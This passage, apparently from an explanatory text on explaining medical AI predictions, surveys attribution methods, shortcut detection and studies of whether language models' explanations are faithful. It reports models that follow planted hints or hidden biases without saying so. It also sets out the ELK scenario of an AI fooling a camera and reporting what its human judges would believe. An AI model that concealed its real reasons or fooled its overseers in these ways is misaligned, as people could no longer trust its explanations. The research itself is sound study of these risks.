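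For the insulin alarm, the gradient for insulin at the point (α, α) is 1 − 2α. It is positive for the first half of the line and negative for the second, so Integrated Gradients also gives zero for both inputs. The plain gradient at (1,1) is −1, which is more useful here.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that their method, Integrated Gradients, can give different scores from Shapley values. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. They had also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims,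 and they prove new versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), produces heat maps for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter in the last scanning layer yields a coarse grid, *A*ᵏ, that records where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on each cell of a grid and averages the results to get one weight per filter, *a*ₖ. It then adds up the grids using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

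heat map = max(0, Σₖ *a*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretches over the image. On a chest X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each cell covers about 3 centimetres. A radiologist can see that the area near the shoulder mattered, but may not be able to tell whether the network used the collarbone or a letter printed beside it. The map also leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, because the method sets negative values to zero.

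### What a user can infer from a score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem with the insulin alarm is general for methods that meet two conditions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

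Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two claims about the model using only one patient's scores, for example whether the risk rises or falls with potassium near this patient's level. Any rule for choosing has two success rates, its lowest across the models where the first claim is true and its lowest across those where the second is true. Their theorem is that these two rates can't add up to more than 1.

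A coin flip achieves ½ and ½, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0. Each pair also adds up to 1, and neither method uses the scores. In this sense, a user can do no better than random guessing.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose two models predict risk from potassium alone, the baseline is 4.0, and the patient's level is 5.0. In the first model, risk rises steadily from 0.1 at 4.0 to 0.3 at 5.0 and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 0.1 at 4.0 to 0.4 at 4.8, then falls, passing through 0.3 at 5.0. Completeness requires potassium's score to be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in both models, yet a slight rise in this patient's potassium would increase the risk in the first and reduce it in the second. The linearity condition extends this construction to models with many inputs.

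The theorem applies only if the model could be of either kind. Neural networks are flexible enough to be either, but linear models are not, because their slope can't change between the baseline and the patient. The user still has to know the baseline to interpret a linear model's scores. If the baseline is the average patient, someone with below-average potassium gets a negative score for it, even in a model where more potassium always means more risk. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the question is about a small enough change, because the gradient measures the effect of such a change. It still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients for small changes, because their scores depend on what the model does far away at the baseline.

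A worst-case result is weak evidence of how often users will go wrong in practice. For one simple family of curved models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets, though those tests concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about.

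Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the inputs and running the model again. For the insulin alarm, two extra runs, one without insulin and one without glucose, show what the scores missed. For smooth models, they calculate how many runs are needed to detect whether changing some inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of sensitive models without wrongly flagging any others. By the same formula, a single input needs only five runs, but 20 inputs would need about 200 million. Rerunning the model therefore works well for testing a particular input but very badly for searching through all 2,000.

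### Whether the scores depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what an image network has learned, a more basic requirement than accuracy. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether its heat maps changed. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize which label went with which picture. A heat map that looks the same after either change can't be explaining what the network learned.

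Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. Its combination with Grad-CAM also failed. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, partly because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some of the heat maps, so a map can look convincing without depending on the model.

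*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity check results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Failing on one task is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies this check to an image classifier designed so that people can read its output patch by patch, and reports that the maps changed substantially when the weights did. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but a map could depend on the weights and still be wrong about which regions mattered.

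### When methods disagree

Users who run several explanation methods on one prediction often get different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used them at work, and 21 had encountered this. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, contains seven facts about each criminal defendant and a label for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

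On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches (rank correlation 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient were almost uncorrelated across pixels (0.001).

Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed with its smoothed version, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a small change, while the second takes account of the input's size or its distance from a baseline. The insulin alarm shows the same split, with −1 from the gradient and 0 from Integrated Gradients. SHAP agrees with Integrated Gradients there and both are unhelpful, so choosing the score that most methods agree on can mislead.

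In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners were asked what they did when explanation methods disagreed. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. They rarely chose a method based on the question they wanted answered.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, concludes that the field should focus on verifying outputs instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. It argues that an explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful one would make the model itself readable. This standard is very high, since an explanation can be accurate about one input without covering others, and someone can test that accuracy by changing the input. The paper accepts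 that explanation tools are useful for debugging. Their best-known successes have been in that work.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

In an early success for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The fault was easy to recognise because it takes no expertise to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

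In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut when nobody knows what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For instance, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from the youngest age group. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of them to the linked category, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

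They then measured how similar the resulting heat maps were. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. For the tag on hand X-rays, the scores were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant model on tagged images, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
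| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag-reliant model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The results in the top row are encouraging for a developer who already suspects the tag and has tagged images to try. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model was ignoring it (middle row), which is a problem even for that developer.

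The bottom row represents a developer who suspects nothing and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this developer. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly indistinguishable maps for the two models. The other three methods produced maps that were weakly similar, but a real developer has only one of the two models and could not know that its maps should look different. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

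The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those who were not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, which was still not low enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group used a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag".

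*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts. This is plausible for shortcuts as conspicuous as a printed tag, but much less so for a blurred background.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 with it came mostly from figures in scientific publications. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from Spain.

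Heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted features that radiologists don't use to diagnose COVID-19, such as the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and markers labeling the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspicion directly by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This test was essential because the maps in Adebayo's experiments often highlighted a tag that the model did not use.

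The error was recognisable because the researchers had reason to suspect the data before they looked at any map, the drop in performance confirmed that something was wrong, and the shortcut was a visible object with no medical meaning. Testing at another hospital would not have been enough by itself, because patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images, including in the Spanish data. A network that relied on positioning could therefore keep some of its accuracy there.

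Other items in heat maps are harder to interpret. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heat maps that highlight the lower lungs as well as breathing tubes and heart-monitor wires, which it describes only as possible shortcuts. A breathing tube is at least a sign that the patient is very ill. To find out whether the network relied on the tube, someone would have to remove it from the image and run the network again.

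### Models built to be readable

Some models need no separate explanation because people can inspect the whole formula. The main example is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

The simple hospital formula is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. If the lines can bend, the model can assign higher risk to both very low and very high potassium, for example, and a doctor can check this on one graph.

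A plain GAM cannot represent the insulin alarm, because the effect of insulin depends on glucose. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) noted in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* that GAMs were significantly less accurate than complex models because they left out interactions like this one. They added a small number of terms that each combine two inputs. The software first fits the separate curves, then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. Each pair appears as a coloured grid. For the insulin alarm, the grid would have four squares, and a nurse could see that the two with only one infusion were dangerous.

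This type of model exposed the best-known error in the field, though an older system had already revealed it. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals treated them so aggressively that they died less often than others.

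The neural network had presumably learned the same thing and might have sent these patients home. The team decided against using it, mainly because they could not tell what else it had learned. The mistake about these patients was a target error, as defined earlier, because the data recorded deaths among treated patients as a stand-in for the risk they would face without treatment.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, reanalyzed the data with a GAM that included ten pairs of inputs. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which Caruana and colleagues suspected had the same cause. Caruana later added heart disease and noted that the rule-based system had missed both that and chest pain. The graphs also revealed quirks in how the hospitals had recorded their data. For instance,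 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, which turned out to mean normal or not measured.

The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted what almost everyone believes. Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question it. A false pattern that matched expectations would be just as visible on its graph, but readers would have no reason to question it. Recognising the error also required knowing what the model was for. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care would be right to count asthma as lowering the risk.

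Once a doctor has identified such a pattern, it is easy to correct by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, probably because the model could then learn the same pattern from related inputs, such as asthma drugs, where it would be harder to see.

The readable model was as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as the opaque ones here. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, the GAM with pairs reached 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best opaque model they trained and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural network from the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so it was roughly as accurate as the GAM. On a much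 larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the GAM with pairs and the best opaque model scored almost the same, at 0.7833 and 0.7835.

These comparisons date from 2015 and concern tables in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as age or heart rate. A pixel in an X-ray has no fixed meaning, since it may show a rib in one patient and a lung in the next, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. A model's size also limits how much of it people can read. A doctor could go through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the invented hospital tool would have 2,000 curves and nearly two million possible pairs. Even if the software kept only the best ten pairs, reading all the graphs at a minute each would take a doctor more than 33 hours.

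## Reasons and sources given by the model itself

A language model can give reasons for its recommendation in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than 2,000 feature scores. Suppose a language model attached to the invented hospital tool recommends stopping Mrs Jones's ibuprofen because she also takes warfarin and the combination can cause serious bleeding. This reason is plausible if it sounds right to the reader. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the recommendation. It supports the conclusion if it is true and justifies stopping the drug.

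A plausible explanation may not be faithful. The warfarin reason is plausible and a good ground for stopping ibuprofen, but it would be unfaithful if the model had recommended this only because an old note contained the words "stop ibuprofen". Citing the old note would then be faithful, but the note would be a poor reason to change anyone's drugs.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten laypeople and five doctors rated three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions. The laypeople rated the three about equally, while the doctors saw clear differences.

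A pharmacist can check whether the warfarin reason supports the conclusion without knowing anything about the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) recommends treating a model's reasons this way, as arguments for a person to evaluate. The two drugs interact whatever caused the model to mention them, so the paper's further claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation seems too strong. Faithfulness matters for what the pharmacist can't check from a single case, such as whether something unmentioned influenced the advice and whether the model will treat the next patient the same way.

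### Planting a cue

One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their chain of thought. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

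Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in the form of text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Size made little difference. Young also scored the same cases by searching for keywords, with three other models judging those where the search found nothing:

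| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

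The two columns differ most for the professor hint, probably because the keyword search counts any mention. It would count a chain of thought that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently, while the judge might not. The hint's wording also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A model's faithfulness score therefore means little without the details of the test.

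Someone who receives a recommendation may see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers may just be too short to repeat it. Either way, a hospital that shows staff only the answer withholds the text most likely to reveal the hint's influence.

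Afolabi and colleagues ran a medical version with GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two models almost never did. Claude still followed the hint about as often as the others, so mentioning it did not protect against it. The models rarely chose option B when it was wrong, even after seeing three solved examples in which B was always correct.

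Tests with planted cues can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other influences. They gave seven models hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A separate language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. Software then wrote versions of many applications with and without each attribute, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. An attribute counted as an unstated influence if flips in one direction clearly outnumbered those in the other, and the tested model's reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

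Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the applicant's debt relative to income as the reason. It approved the other, with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. Random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to be the cause, since it should flip decisions equally often in both directions.

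A loan officer who read either explanation alone would find nothing wrong with it, because the debt was real and relevant to the decision. Researchers could detect the unmentioned influence only by comparing versions of the same application, and they needed many pairs to show that it was systematic.

### Removing a stated reason

Researchers can also test the reasons a model gives by deleting one from the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered each question and named five clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers then removed each concept in turn and asked again.

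One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It gave the same answer when the researchers removed the cleft palate and small jaw from the question, but a different one when they removed the heart defect. The answer also changed when they removed "DiGeorge syndrome", but it is unclear what they deleted, because that was the model's own conclusion and the case as printed never mentions it.

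Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the model often reaches correct answers through shortcuts, then justifies them in plausible clinical language.

This result can also arise when a model's explanations are faithful. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever at least three of five findings are present, and accurately lists the findings it used. If a patient has all five, removing any one leaves four, so the diagnosis never changes and the explanation scores 0. If a patient has exactly three, removing any one changes the diagnosis, so the explanation scores 1, even though both explanations are completely faithful. The test measures how close the model was to giving a different answer. Models are usually further from doing so on easy questions, which they also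 tend to get right. One model, MiniMax, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, which fits this account.

Some of the changes may also have nothing to do with the concept removed. Bolla and colleagues separately reworded each question while trying to keep its content the same, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after removing a cited concept |
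|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, rewording the text changed the answer at least as often as removing a reason the model had cited did. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole text and might accidentally drop a detail. A better control would remove details the model had not cited, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the side markers. Without that control, nobody can tell how many answers changed because a reason was removed and how many changed because they were unstable.

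Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But each model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% across repeated runs, so the measure may count different wordings of the same concept as different concepts.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on their three models. Each reasoning step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on, and they blanked out one quotation at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the answer. They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers spoiled, and the two groups differ greatly in size. GPT-5 had answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Its published figures imply that a removal corrected roughly a third of the 8 and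 spoiled about 5% of the 92. Nearly twice as many answers were therefore spoiled as corrected, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

A low score in a removal test is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time misses the combined effect of several. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that after the relevant words are removed, a model may still answer from what it learned in training, and that deletions can leave unnatural text that the model responds to oddly. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) still considers the study by Afolabi and colleagues the closest thing to a clinical test of faithfulness. It notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions, and that nobody has yet built a version for free text or for patients followed over time.

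### Comparing influence with mention

A model could pass the planted-cue test by mentioning every detail in the question, whether or not it mattered. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure that takes this into account. They insert a word or phrase into each question and record whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. The measure is the correlation between the two:

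φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of insertions that changed the answer and appeared in the explanation, *b* the number that only changed the answer, *c* the number that only appeared in the explanation, and *d* the number that did neither. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, then φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/2,500 = 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion gets no credit, because *b* and *d* are then both zero.

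Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, including patients with possible heart disease or diabetes, and collected a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

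(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about that model and aren't just sensible guesses about the case.

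However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with the religion example, because a stated reason can improve predictions on average while leaving out an influence that changes a few percent of decisions. Reading a model's explanations would help someone learn how it generally behaves, but they could not rely on any one explanation to be complete.

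### Training models to explain faithfully

Developers can reward a model for faithful explanations if they can measure faithfulness during training. Cheah and colleagues did this with two 8-billion-parameter models, rewarding an explanation for mentioning an inserted word if the word had changed the answer, and for omitting it if not. For randomly inserted words, the correlation (φ) between changing the answer and being mentioned rose from near zero to 0.536 in one model and 0.404 in the other. Simpler training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer, but their explanations still left such words out.

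The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of cue. After training on random words, one model reached only 0.178 on phrases such as a teacher's opinion, and the other showed no similar gain. Cheah and colleagues measured each word's influence only once, before training. If training changed the model's answers, it could have rewarded explanations of decisions the model no longer made.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how its answer would change if a hint were removed. The training examples gave correct predictions for the model as it was before training. The researchers also penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers, but some changed anyway. In those cases, its explanations matched its new behaviour, instead of the old behaviour they had been trained on, 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.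 Without the penalty, explanations matched the old behaviour better. Training on outdated examples can therefore still produce explanations that match the model's current behaviour, provided that the model doesn't change too much.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state rules that matched its behaviour. The model described how it handled a type of request, such as one for hate speech, and separately responded to actual requests. Training rewarded agreement between the descriptions and the responses. When another model used the stated rules to predict refusals, its accuracy rose from 36% before training to 92% afterwards. Developers can also hold the rules fixed and train the behaviour to match them, which may be better when the stated rule is the one they want.

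These studies used mostly small models, and none tested clinical advice. They also relied on checks that are not always available. Researchers can test whether a word changed a model's answer by running the model again without it, but rerunning the model cannot establish whether a patient is bleeding internally.

### When people can't tell which answers are true

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system has information that its human judges lack. The system controls a vault that contains a diamond. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a few of these would leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there.

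To predict such a video correctly, the system must represent the tampering in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

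At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the system's internal information into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so training doesn't favour either. If people mislabel ten, the translator matches 990 labels and the simulator still matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. In the complicated cases, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into believing it is.

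A hospital could create the same problem by training a system on doctors' ratings of its answers. If the system reported a bleed that the doctors could not see, they would rate the answer badly. They could correct the rating after a scan the next day, but many questions about patients never get such a clear answer.

Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the organisation behind the thought experiment, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator and looked for a counterexample to each. In early 2022 the organisation also ran a contest, which drew 197 proposals. The main ideas from both included these:

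| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person tamper with the vault and label the result | This person knows things that someone watching the video would miss | The reporter could simulate a better-informed person, who would still miss tampering based on physics that no human knows |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People could then label more complicated cases correctly | Training a network may discover some things far more cheaply than any process people can follow |
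| Penalise complicated reporters | A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large network could be even more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | Looking up a fact should take less work than simulating a person | Simulating a person may be easy for the questions used in training |
| Penalise use of the later stages of the calculation | A translator can stop at the theft, but a simulator needs the final video | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
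| Require similar answers in similar situations | A simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering is too quick for the camera to record | The network may represent very different situations almost identically, like two sentences that differ only by "not" |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI system | True answers should contain more information | The reporter could hide information in its choice of words |

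Christiano and colleagues found the penalty on slow reporters more promising than the proposals they had considered earlier, because a clever choice of training questions might make simulation require a lot of computation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 contest entries won prizes for overcoming all the counterexamples published up to then, but the organisers described new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

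A counterexample in this method only has to be conceivable, so it rules out a guarantee without showing that real systems will learn to simulate their judges. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on simple cases would answer honestly in harder ones, and noted that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to flipping a coin. The ratings don't determine which reporter training produces, but other features of training might heavily favour one. For a user, a good record on questions people can check is therefore weaker evidence about questions they can't.

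### What a citation can establish

A reader can look up a source the model cites and check whether it exists and, separately, whether it supports the statement. Neither check shows whether the source caused the model to make the statement.

The easiest thing to check about a cited source is whether it exists. A language model that writes a reference from memory generates it one token at a time, like any other text, so it can combine real authors and a real journal with a title that nobody has published. A system that retrieves documents can avoid this error by copying the reference from its index.

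Someone has to read a cited source to check whether it supports the recommendation. Suppose the ward's language model recommends an adult dose and cites a real guideline, but the cited passage concerns children. The link works, but the passage doesn't support the recommendation. A source can also support a statement that is wrong, as the withdrawn guideline from the hypothetical hospital would.

Audits of whether sources support a model's answers can give very different figures for the same system, depending on whether they count individual statements or whole answers. Suppose each answer contains ten statements, and each statement has an independent 95% chance of being supported. About 95% of statements would be supported, but only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of answers would be supported throughout. Neither figure would account for relevant sources that the answers left out.

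To find out whether a document caused the statement, an analyst can remove it from the retrieved material and run the model again. This has the same weakness as other removal tests. If three guidelines give the same dose, removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, even if the model used all three. The analyst should also try removing all three together, and changing the dose in one of them to see whether the answer changes too. If the model gives the same dose every time, it probably learned the dose in training and added the citation afterwards.

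A doctor who only wants to confirm a dose may not care whether the model used the guideline it cites, because a reliable source that supports the dose is enough. It matters much more to the person who maintains the system, because if the model learned a wrong dose in training, correcting the cited guideline will not reliably stop it from recommending that dose for the next patient.

### Tracing an output to the training data

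When the cause lies in the training data, an analyst can ask how the output would change without a particular example. Suppose the hospital tool estimated Mrs Jones's risk by looking up the 50 past patients most like her. If 10 of them had deteriorated, her risk would be 20%. Without one of those 10, it would be 9/49, or 18.4%, so that patient's record added 1.6 percentage points.

For a model with trained parameters, the exact answer requires removing the example and training again. Doing this for each of Comet's 118 million patients is out of the question. One shortcut estimates the result from the finished model. If *L*(*z*) is the model's error on training example *z*, *n* is the number of examples, and *f*(*x*) is the output for the current patient, then removing *z* changes the output by approximately

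(1/*n*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*), measures how the error on the example changes as each parameter changes. *H* measures how sharply the average error curves as the parameters move, so *H*⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the other examples limit the shift this example causes in the parameters. The first gradient, ∇*f*(*x*), converts that shift into a change in this patient's output.

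The formula assumes that training has continued until small adjustments no longer reduce the error, which is often untrue of large networks. *H* also has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. That is too many to calculate, so analysts have to simplify further. They can test the resulting estimates by retraining a smaller model without a few of the examples and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones.

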